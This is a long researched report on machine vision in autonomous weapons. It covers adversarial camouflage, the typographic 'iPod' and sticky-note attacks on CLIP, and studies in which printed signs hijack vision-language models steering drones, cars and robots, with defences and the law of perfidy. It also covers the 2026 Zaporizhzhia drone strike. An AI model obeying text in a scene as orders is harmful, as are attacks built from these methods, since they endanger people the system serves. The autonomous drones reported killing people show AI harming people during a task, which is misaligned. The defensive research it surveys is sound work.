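A human sentry would have noticed giggling from a box, but the software had been trained only on people walking. The test therefore reflected the limits of six days of training data as much as those of machine vision in general, and Scharre said that it did not represent what AI could do by 2023. The account is also one official's recollection, with no published data behind it. Developers could have fixed the software's failures with the somersault and the box in an afternoon of extra filming, but they would have had to think of those tricks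 first, and the Marines needed only a day to come up with new ones.

### Simulators, scale models and roads

Fooling image recognition is much easier under controlled conditions than outdoors, but controlled tests are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, tested altered vehicles in a driving simulator and used 1:24 scale model cars, about 20 centimetres long, for its "real-world" tests. A full-size truck picks up mud and dust, drives through shadow and appears in compressed video from a moving aircraft. Success on a model car is evidence that recognition software has a weakness, but it is weak evidence of how often a disguise would save a driver's life.

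Ordinary military camouflage gives a more realistic comparison. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* used web photographs of real vehicles under branches, netting and special coverings. Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart, since many have the same turret, hull and tracks. The photographs were taken close up from the ground, so identifying the vehicles from a drone would be harder. Camouflaged pictures were also scarce, and the study had them for only seven of its 15 vehicle types.

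Image recognition makes errors in real conditions even without disguise. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. It added that automatic guidance onto the target normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones; the Hornet is a drone of this type. At long range, blur makes a truck hard to recognise but also softens the painted stripes, so paint could have a larger or smaller effect outdoors than in a simulator.

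The paint's protection also depends on the type of camera. Marijan noted that thermal sensors pick up the heat of an engine or body, so the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds, of the London think tank RUSI, added that this depends on whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off, or whether crews combine it with thermal camouflage.

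### Whether the stripes have saved a truck

Ukrainian officers say the paint does not work. *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promising to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos". He gave no figures. For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026), Okunev spent several days with a Hornet crew that July. One operator told him that he would not say too much, but that the Russians "should definitely keep doing it". He may have said this because the stripes are useless, or because they make trucks easier to see. An officer whose drones were missing striped trucks would also have good reason not to admit it.

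Pictures of burnt striped trucks would not show whether the stripes work, because a truck that a drone overlooked doesn't appear in a strike video. Charter 97 cites an open-source project that counted more than 60 burnt trucks on two highways in three weeks of May, almost all of them presumably unpainted. A fair test would need the number of striped and plain trucks that passed under the drones on the same roads, and the share of each that the software flagged. Ukraine's drone units may have recordings that would show this, but they have no reason to publish them during the war.

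The answer also depends on who picks the target. Brave1 says a human always authorises a strike. Okunev watched a crew work this way. The operator placed a cursor over a vehicle and confirmed it, and the drone then guided itself to impact. An officer from Ukraine's Azov corps, interviewed by Altman (2026) in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, is less categorical. He says the drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, that a person "usually" takes the final decision, and that his unit's policy reserves it for the operator.

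An operator who watches the whole video would probably spot a striped truck more easily than a plain one, because the stripes stand out to the human eye. Newdick therefore thinks they are meant for the search phase, when software scans the road alone. One person may be supervising several Hornets and looking mainly at what the software flags. That person can reject a civilian lorry that the software has wrongly flagged, but may never see a striped truck that it has missed. The Azov officer said the whole process could run without a human "if necessary", so his unit could drop the operator's check by changing its policy, without changing the drone.

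## Perception that reads text, and how it can be misled

Russian crews painted stripes on their trucks to make them look unfamiliar to recognition software. Misleading text instead relies on the software's ability to read and interpret it.

An older image classifier cannot read in any useful sense, because it treats lettering as another pattern of light and dark. It cannot interpret a word that never appeared in training. It also cannot follow a written order, because it can only choose from a fixed list of labels.

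*QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that vision-language models treat writing in an image as evidence of what the image shows, and that the writing can also act as an instruction that changes what the model does. For example, a false name on the side of a lorry could mislead the model about what the lorry is, and a sign ordering a drone to turn back could act as an instruction.

### How a word becomes a label

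In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, a model the company had just released, classified the apple as an iPod.

The mistake follows from the way CLIP works, which Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, describe. CLIP has two parts, trained together on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. One part turns a picture into a long list of numbers, *u*, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length, *v*. Training adjusts both parts until the lists for a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction, which the program measures as

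similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|).

To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the closest. A user can therefore add a new kind of object by naming it, without retraining the model. But a word written in the picture also brings the picture closer to phrases containing that word, so CLIP may pick the phrase that matches the lettering instead of the one that matches the object.

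A small change in similarity scores can change CLIP's answer. In an invented example, the labelled apple has a similarity of 0.25 to "apple" and 0.28 to "iPod". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before softmax converts them to percentages, so the gap of 0.03 becomes 3. Since exp(3) is about 20, the odds are about 20 to 1 for "iPod", a probability of about 95 percent. An operator who saw only that percentage could not tell that it came from the paper label rather than the fruit.

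### A thousand sticky notes

The apple was a single demonstration, but Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs in *SCAM*. Nine people used their own phones to photograph everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. The researchers also made a clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note, so any difference in a model's results between the two versions comes from the writing.

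Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models similar to CLIP. Some later papers write "26 percent" instead, which is nearly the same here because most of these models started close to 100 percent accuracy.

The test gave each model only two answers to choose from, the object and the written word, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. One OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent, so it chose the written word about twice as often as the object. In practice, a false word would matter only if the system had reason to consider it as an answer. The test therefore probably overstates how often a random word would cause trouble, though an enemy would not choose words at random.

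Westerhoff and colleagues also tested larger models that can hold a conversation about a picture. GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, while a small open model, llava-llama3, lost 59. One model with 90 billion parameters lost twice as many points as another with 34 billion, but the larger ones generally did better. This is a problem for drones, whose small onboard computers cannot easily run the largest models.

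### From a wrong label to a wrong action

A model that writes answers or plans may also mistake words in an image, such as writing on a wall, for instructions. Its vision and text components convert the image and the user's instructions into numbers, which a language model processes together. Nothing in this design guarantees that the language model will follow only the user's instructions.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 to test whether signs could change what a machine does. They presented the work in 2026 at an IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning. InternVL2.5 is an open model that can run on a robot's own hardware, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

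In one simulation, a drone had to choose between a safe roof and a dangerous one for an emergency landing. In another, a drone had to find a particular police force's patrol car. A third test used real street photographs, and a driving program had to decide what the car should do, for instance when pedestrians were crossing. Finally, the researchers printed signs and tested them on a small robot car in a university building, with another robot blocking its way. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

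| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated | 0 | 72.8 | 15.5 | 66.4 |
| Drone tracking a car, simulated | 0 | 92.0 | 14.5 | 92.5 |
| Driving, from photographs | 6.2 | 81.8 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| Robot car, two set-ups | 4.3 | 87.8 and 92.5 | 17.4 | 54.3 and 42.1 |

The paper's summary reports up to 95.5 percent for tracking, slightly above the averages in its main results. Its claim of at least 87 percent on a real vehicle holds only for GPT-4o.

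The columns without a sign matter, because InternVL often made the dangerous choice unaided. If a sign never corrects an error, the share of good decisions that it spoils is

(rate with sign − rate without) ÷ (100 − rate without).

In the driving test, this gives (81.8 − 6.2) ÷ 93.8, or about 81 percent, for GPT-4o, and (54.7 − 29.4) ÷ 70.6, or about 36 percent, for InternVL. InternVL was harder to mislead, but it was also worse at the task to begin with.

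In one of the robot car's recorded answers, GPT-4o identified the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Better vision alone would not have prevented this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle and gave the sign more weight.

The tracking result of 92 percent is less damning than it looks. In the example scene, the real police car was unmarked and the model could not confirm whose it was, while the false lettering was on a civilian car. Most people recognise a patrol car by its lettering, so a human observer might have made the same mistake, at least from a distance.

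GPT-4o did very well against the sticky notes and badly against the signs. The notes carried words unrelated to the object, while Burbano and colleagues had chosen the text on their signs for the task and the model. They think the signs made for GPT-4o carried over to new scenes better than those made for InternVL because GPT-4o reads text better. A force that bought a model because of its *SCAM* score could therefore find that it does badly against text chosen to mislead it.

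Iranmanesh and Liu traced the effect of wrong labels on a robot's physical actions in a simulated home, where the robot had to fetch an object. Stickers bearing the object's name misled it in 40 of 59 trials (67.8 percent), though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 78 percent. The robot saved each label in a map of the rooms and kept using it after the sticker was out of view. In some trials it picked up and delivered the wrong object. A weapon's track of a target can retain a wrong identity in the same way.

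### How much this says about weapons

None of these systems was a weapon. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund *CHAI*, which shows that the American military is interested in the problem but doesn't establish that any American weapon has it.

Burbano and colleagues also assumed that the attackers in *CHAI* had advantages an enemy might lack. The attackers knew the machine's general task and standing instructions, and could test signs on the same model beforehand. An army would keep those instructions secret, but it can lose them if a drone is captured. Even attackers with this knowledge often failed when they used simple signs. In two of the paper's examples, someone holds up a plain sign telling the car to go, and the program still stops for pedestrians. An earlier method of generating misleading text succeeded in only 6 percent of GPT-4o's landing trials.

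Newer work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for depending on a particular task, question or model, and for working poorly in real conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, assumed an attacker who knows the kind of place but not what the user will ask. They photographed more than 200 real settings through smart glasses and tested 12 widely used models. The attacks succeeded up to 96 percent of the time in simulation and up to 60 percent in the real world. Both figures are maximums, so a typical attack did worse, and the gap between them suggests that simulations can overstate how well attacks work. Someone wearing smart glasses near a doorway also has a much easier view of any lettering than a drone looking down at a road.

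Models differ too much for one result to apply to all of them. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested four models with a different kind of attack, harmful requests written out as images. The highest success rates ranged from 8 percent for GPT-4o to about 75 percent for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-4o, which three of these studies used, dates from 2024. Its successors may resist signs better, or may follow them more readily because they read better. An army would have to test the model it plans to use and retest it after each update.

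### What an enemy would want

An enemy could use text to make a real target pass as friendly or protected (a false negative), to divert an attack onto something else (a false positive), or to make a machine abandon its mission. The tracking test resembles diversion, since the drone followed the wrong car, and Li and colleagues included attacks that make a model refuse its task. But none of the experiments with signs or stickers tested whether writing could make a military vehicle pass as an ambulance or as one of the attacker's own.

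### Keeping orders apart from scenery

The most obvious defence is to treat anything the camera reads as information about the scene and never as an order. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the robot's task and its observations. An attacker may tamper with the task before the robot receives it, or leave the task alone and put text where the robot will observe it.

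Burbano and colleagues doubt that authenticating instructions would work in open places. A self-driving car has to obey a road worker with a hand-held sign, and nobody can give every road worker a password. This objection is much weaker for a weapon, because its commanders are a closed group with encrypted radios and it doesn't need to follow signs held up by strangers.

Telling the model to ignore written orders would be a weak way to apply the rule, because the same model would have to identify which words were orders. Limiting what the model's output can do would be stronger. If the model can only describe what it sees and a separate program controls the mission, a sign cannot cancel the mission directly. The sign can still make the description wrong, however. The rule doesn't protect against a false name on the side of a lorry, for example, because the name is not an order.

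*CHAI* lists several defences but tests none of them. Li and colleagues tested two. The first is a filter that finds suspicious text and masks it before the model sees the picture. The second looks for abnormal signals inside the model's vision component and weakens them. They report that both made attacks on their own photographs less successful and less harmful, while leaving the model useful for its normal tasks. An attacker who knew about the filter might get past it more often than the attacks in those tests did.

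Other researchers have tried to fix CLIP itself. Iranmanesh and Liu describe one method that adds a learned marker to each candidate label and another that switches off the small parts of the network that pass on written words. Both reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. Training data also makes a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy on the sticky-note photographs ranged from 68 to 92 percent across ten versions of one model that differed only in their training data.

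A weapon that ignored all writing would be harder to fool, but it would also miss some of the signs civilians use to show that they should not be attacked. Journalists write "PRESS" on their vests and cars, aid agencies put their names on lorries, and ambulances often carry the word "ambulance" as well as an emblem.

### Checking with something that cannot read

A second recogniser that has never learned to connect pictures with language should not make the same mistake. Iranmanesh and Liu judged that stickers would not affect their household robot's original object detector because it did not use joint training on images and text. They inferred this from the detector's design and did not measure it, but the inference is reasonable. To make the attack possible, they had to add CLIP and let it overrule the detector, which suggests that designers should not let a reading model overrule the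 other recogniser by itself.

Radar and thermal sensors offer more protection against misleading text, because ordinary lettering hardly changes a vehicle's movement or the heat of its engine. If the camera's software reports a bus but the thermal image shows the hot tracks of a tank, the disagreement is a reason to look again.

This check works only where the two possibilities differ physically. A thermal sight would show much the same engine in an army KamAZ truck and a civilian one, so it could not expose false lettering on either. In such cases, how much the lettering should count in a decision to fire depends on how likely the enemy is to fake it, and the law is meant to influence that likelihood.

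### Ruses and perfidy

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I (1977) permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Most misleading text would count as a ruse because it involves no claim to legal protection. Examples include a sign that makes a drone turn round and a label that falsely identifies a missile launcher as a wreck.

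The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles someone to protection, or obliges the enemy to give it, with intent to betray that trust. The article's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status.

Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* divides the prohibition of perfidy into four conditions. The protection must come from the law of war itself, the act must invite the enemy's confidence in that protection, the deceiver must intend to betray that confidence, and the result must be death, injury or, on the wider view, capture. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that customary law covers capture, but the United States does not accept this. Damage to property alone is not enough. An army that marked a supply truck as an aid lorry and drove it past a drone would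 therefore not have broken this rule. It would have broken the rule if soldiers hidden inside got out and shot someone who had let them through.

Articles 38 and 39 fill part of this gap. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other protective emblems, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and allows use of the United Nations emblem only with that organisation's permission. Article 39 bans using the flags, military emblems, insignia and uniforms of neutral countries. It also bans using the enemy's during attacks, or to shield or favour military operations. Painting the enemy's national marking on a truck to protect it from the enemy's drones would break that rule.

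It is less clear whether these articles cover plain words, because they refer to emblems, signs, flags and uniforms. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed over whether an email that falsely appeared to come from a Red Cross address, but did not show the emblem, would be unlawful. A lorry marked with the words "Red Cross" but without the emblem raises much the same question.

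An example with invented figures illustrates the reason for these rules. Suppose a road carries one ambulance for every 20 army trucks, and 95 percent of ambulances carry the word, as do 1 percent of trucks by accident. The odds that a vehicle with the word is an ambulance are then 0.95 to 0.20, a probability of about 83 percent. If the army starts to put the word on one truck in ten, the odds fall to 0.95 to 2, or about 32 percent. Nine trucks in ten still do not carry the word, but it is now much weaker evidence that a vehicle is an ambulance, which puts the crews of real ambulances at greater risk.

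### Whether a machine can have confidence

Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. If an autonomous weapon holds its fire because it read a false sign, it is not clear that anyone was led to believe something false.

Price (2020), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, argues that only a person can be the victim of perfidy, because an adversary is someone who can be killed, injured or captured, and a computer stores and processes information without believing it. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime also requires that the accused invited the confidence of "one or more persons". The Tallinn experts split over a case in which an attacker kills an official by sending a false software update to his pacemaker. Most thought the attack perfidious, but a minority held that confidence requires a human being.

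The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, describes the opposite case. In their hypothetical, a convoy of unmanned vehicles broadcasts humanitarian codes, and the defenders' software classifies it as medical and withholds fire. Minutes later, the convoy releases armed drones that kill people. White, Kwik and Velenczei would say the machine relied on the false signal if the signal caused it to give the protection that the law requires. Without this test, they warn, an army that built its weapons to respect protected status would make them easier to exploit, and would have a reason to build them differently.

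Two of the three had earlier leaned toward the opposite view. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, preferred the view that machines only execute their programming and cannot be fooled. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to deceive a machine in the sense Article 37 requires, though she noted a growing debate about whether the law should change.

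Price has the stronger argument about wording, but his practical case is weaker outside computer networks. He points out that nearly everything in cyberspace is civilian, so attackers there can hardly avoid blending in, and a broad rule against deceiving computers would forbid too much. Armies do not face the same constraint with trucks, which they can leave unmarked.

The human-only reading also produces odd results. As Kwik noted in 2024, perfidy is easier to establish if an operator cancels a strike because the software shows a protected label, since the sign has then deceived a person. The same sign might be lawful if no operator were watching. It seems more sensible to look at the commander who set the weapon to spare ambulances. The commander decided in advance to trust a certain kind of sign, and the enemy abused that trust, even if no one was watching. A criminal court might still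 reject this approach, because courts usually read criminal definitions narrowly and this one uses the word "persons". A state could then be in breach of the Protocol while the soldier who painted the sign escaped conviction.

### Who answers for diverted fire

If false text turns a weapon on civilians, the side that launched it may not be the only one responsible. Kwik argues that the deceiver's responsibility depends on what he intended and could foresee. Someone who means the weapon to hit civilians is attacking them, just as if he had fired it himself. Someone who only wants the weapon to waste its shots, but can foresee that some will land in a crowd, also takes on an attacker's duties, including the duty to limit the harm. Making a weapon overlook a real target is usually not an attack. William Boothby, another lawyer whom Kwik discusses, is more lenient towards what he calls a parry,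 in which the defender deflects an attack without choosing where it lands.

The side that launched the weapon keeps its own duties. Kwik limits them to deceptions that the side could foresee and identify, which may excuse a force whose software fails because of a pattern no human could notice. That excuse would be hard to use for a written sign, because published research has described this weakness since 2021, and in most of the experiments a person standing beside the camera could have read the words.

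## The autonomous drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine near the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old college student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that nobody had been steering the drone and that its software was meant to choose what to hit. There is no evidence that anyone used a decoy, paint or a false sign to deceive the software. As far as outsiders can reconstruct it, the software's target profile was a propane tank.

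### What happened at the petrol station

The drone was a Molniya ("Lightning"), which looks like a small model aeroplane. Civilian engineers and volunteers worked on the type in garages before the Russian state paid to mass-produce it, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was flying in a group of about six, and the Russians were sending drones at the city in waves, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings.

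Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was to pick the exact target itself. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone never reached one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the drone failed to get round a building near the station and blew up there. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it hit a wall. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, says people were sheltering close by.

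The first official account differed slightly. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* quotes the head of the regional administration, who said that a drone had struck the station's grounds, damaging cars, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy. Karpii was not yet among the dead, so he may have died of his wounds later. The two accounts are consistent if the building stood at the edge of the grounds, or if a second drone from the group hit the cars. Early reports from that day also need some care, because 24 Kanal's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026) had already reported a drone attack on a petrol station in the city that morning, with three people wounded.

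### How investigators concluded that nobody was steering

The investigators were Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic specialists. They examined the wreckage of the fatal drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city, some of which had failed to explode and were largely intact. The investigators all belong to one side in the war, but they showed reporters two of the wrecks and let them photograph the computing module inside each. The American chip company Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with it.

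The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting, which makes remote control by radio very unlikely. Some drones in this war are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead, but these carry a spool that investigators would almost certainly notice. The lack of a link does not show that the drone chose its own target, because older cruise missiles also fly without an operator, to fixed coordinates.

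The module held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. This explains how the drone found the city, but not how it was meant to find a target. The module is also weak evidence that the drone could choose its own target. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile that August, and so far armies have used machine vision on a large scale mainly to keep a drone on a target that an operator has already picked.

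The case for autonomous targeting therefore rests mostly on the code. The Russians had not encrypted the module, and the experts said its code showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. A list of target types would be little use to a drone that flew to fixed coordinates, and without a link to the drone, no operator could have chosen from the list during the flight. Together, the code and the missing antenna are good evidence that the drone was built to select its own target.

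Several parts of this account remain unconfirmed. The reports describe the code without reproducing it. The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, so readers have to rely on the officials' account of it or assume that it resembled the two in the photographs. That is a fair assumption about drones of one model in one series of attacks, and Ukraine had found similar wrecks before 6 July. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. A record of what the software detected in the drone's last few seconds would be stronger evidence than any of this, but none has come to light.

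### Was it a propane tank?

If the software labelled a propane tank "propane tank", it recognised the object correctly. Nobody has shown that it labelled anything before the crash, or that it mistook something else for a tank. The reported failure was in steering, and better recognition would not necessarily have kept the drone further from the building. If a test counted only wrong labels, this attack might have counted as error-free.

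### Was the station a lawful target?

Petrol stations sell propane to ordinary drivers whose cars run on it. A station might qualify as a military objective if army vehicles refuel there, but the shape of its propane tank doesn't show whether they do. The planners had a legal duty to verify this before the attack, and Russia has produced no evidence that this station supplied the Ukrainian army.

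An example with invented figures shows how little recognition contributes. Suppose that one petrol station in 20 supplies the army, and that 90 percent of the objects the software labels as tanks really are tanks. If operators send drones to stations at random, the chance that a labelled object is a real tank at a station the army uses is

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045,

or 4.5 percent. Perfect recognition would raise this to 5 percent. An officer who knew which stations the army used, and sent drones only to those, would raise it to 90 percent with the same software.

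Russian forces hit many petrol stations that summer. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia attacked five gas stations in the Dnipropetrovsk region overnight* reports a series of strikes in the neighbouring region on 1 July that killed a 43-year-old woman. Three days after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, a drone set fire to a petrol station in the city, killing one person and wounding three, according to UNN's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). Planners may have had separate intelligence on each station, but the strikes look more like a campaign against petrol stations in general. Additional Protocol I leaves little room for the argument that every station supports the war because an army can fill up anywhere. Under the Protocol, the test is what a particular object contributes "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

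Even if the station had been full of army lorries, attacking it could still have been unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The expected harm depends on how many people are buying petrol and how far an explosion among gas tanks would spread.

### Could anyone have seen the civilians and stopped the attack?

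The duty to cancel an attack also applies when it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. No one could have seen this in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone sent back no picture. Its camera may have had people in view, but if the software was searching only for tanks, their presence would not have changed its flight. Designers can program a drone to turn away when it detects people, but no such function appears in the published accounts.

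A pilot watching live video might not have saved anyone either. He would have had only a few seconds, the building may have hidden the people behind it, and he might have attacked anyway. The strike team in Kabul had video and still missed a child. But a pilot who saw the people and wanted to spare them could have steered the drone away.

The people who chose the station and the hour were the last who could have protected the three civilians. On whether anyone intended the deaths, Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills out of sight and in a way no one could foresee will probably escape prosecution.

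The argument is weaker for this strike than for others he might have chosen. According to The Insider, the operators picked a specific station, and anyone would expect customers at a petrol station in the afternoon. If the station was civilian and the operators knew it, sending the drone there was a war crime in itself, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill Bubynets, Svirin or Karpii. The gap he describes would be much larger if a drone had strayed and attacked something its operators had never considered.

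### Ten drones near Bakhmut

A month before the Zaporizhzhia strike, New Scientist reported an earlier attack in which the operators left far more to the machine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, on the eastern front. Ten quadcopters flew in what he called "Terminator mode" to an area chosen beforehand. They were set to destroy whatever they found there, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The operators had no video or other link to the drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

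This is thinner evidence than the wrecks in Zaporizhzhia. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy alone and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But he was describing something that Ukraine's rules now forbid, at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, which makes it less likely that he invented it.

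Even if the flight took place just as he says, the later inspection would show that two men were dead and a truck was wrecked, not what hit them. On an active front, a shell or a piloted drone could have done it before the ten drones arrived. Nobody can say what the other drones hit, if anything. One academic told New Scientist that the result must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, which is consistent with the academic's view, but the ban would explain it equally well.

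The drones sent nothing back and destroyed themselves, so most of the evidence about what they did was lost. Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks are hard to check afterwards and easy to deny. Zaporizhzhia was a partial exception only because some drones failed to explode and the modules were not encrypted, and a more careful developer would leave investigators much less evidence.

### Other claims to be first

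New Scientist reported in a headline that autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time, but there were possible earlier cases. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal report from 2025 about three drones that flew towards a Russian position and coordinated when to strike, which is a much smaller step towards autonomy than choosing the target.

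The claim about Zaporizhzhia is narrower. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. A CSIS study written four years into the full-scale war had judged that Russia had "likely" already fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and mentioned "civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if those casualties were wounded, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough. The evidence for the V2U's autonomy was similar. The drone lacked communication parts and had a capable onboard computer, and observers also saw drones that seemed to pick their own targets and use visual markings to stay together.

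### What took the place of positive identification

If the reports are right, nobody could positively identify what either weapon was about to hit. Each weapon relied on a decision people had made before launch.

| | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Near Bakhmut, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it was to attack | One petrol station in a city | An area near the front |
| What it was to attack | Propane tanks, reportedly | Everything it found |
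| What had to be true for the attack to be lawful | The station was a military objective and the harm to civilians would not be excessive | Everyone and everything it might hit was a lawful target |
| Reported means of stopping it after launch | None | None |

Near Bakhmut, the drones relied almost entirely on the boundary of their area to separate targets from civilians. The CAPTOR mine relied on its surroundings in a similar way, but civilians may be present near a front line, unlike in deep water. Several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, and it is not known how close the drones came to any of them. The area could also have contained soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The law protects them, but a weapon set to kill everything it detects would kill them anyway.

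The drone in Zaporizhzhia had a much narrower profile and a single address, yet it killed three civilians, while the drones near Bakhmut are reported to have killed only soldiers. Two incidents cannot establish a rule, but the difference was probably due more to the surroundings than to the software. Because the petrol station was a fixed site, the Russians could have watched it for days to learn whether the army used it, but they could not know in advance exactly who would be there when the drone arrived.

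## How much evidence an autonomous weapon should need

Before the drones flew at Zaporizhzhia and near Bakhmut, somebody had decided what their software would accept as a target, but no public rule set how good the match had to be. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have proposed limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack, where it may search and who must be able to stop it. The main texts give no figure for how certain the identification must be before the weapon fires, so anyone who wants one has to derive it.

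### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department wrote the first version in 2012 to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. Under the 2023 version, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. The directive doesn't say how much judgment is "appropriate" or set an acceptable rate of misidentification.

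President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) sent a letter asking what would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The Pentagon's deadline for the update passed in early September, and it is unclear whether it has issued a new version. Meanwhile, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Even a person with full authority still needs to know how much evidence is enough to justify firing.

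### Who must verify the target, and when

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify their targets. Attackers using an ordinary missile know which building or vehicle they have chosen, but those using an autonomous weapon know only the target profile. Lawyers disagree about when the duty to verify ends.

In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says commanders must ensure before launch that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, for as long as the weapon is active and wherever it can reach. They must also allow for foreseeable changes after launch. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city all day, so the ICRC says such an assessment is possible only under strict limits.

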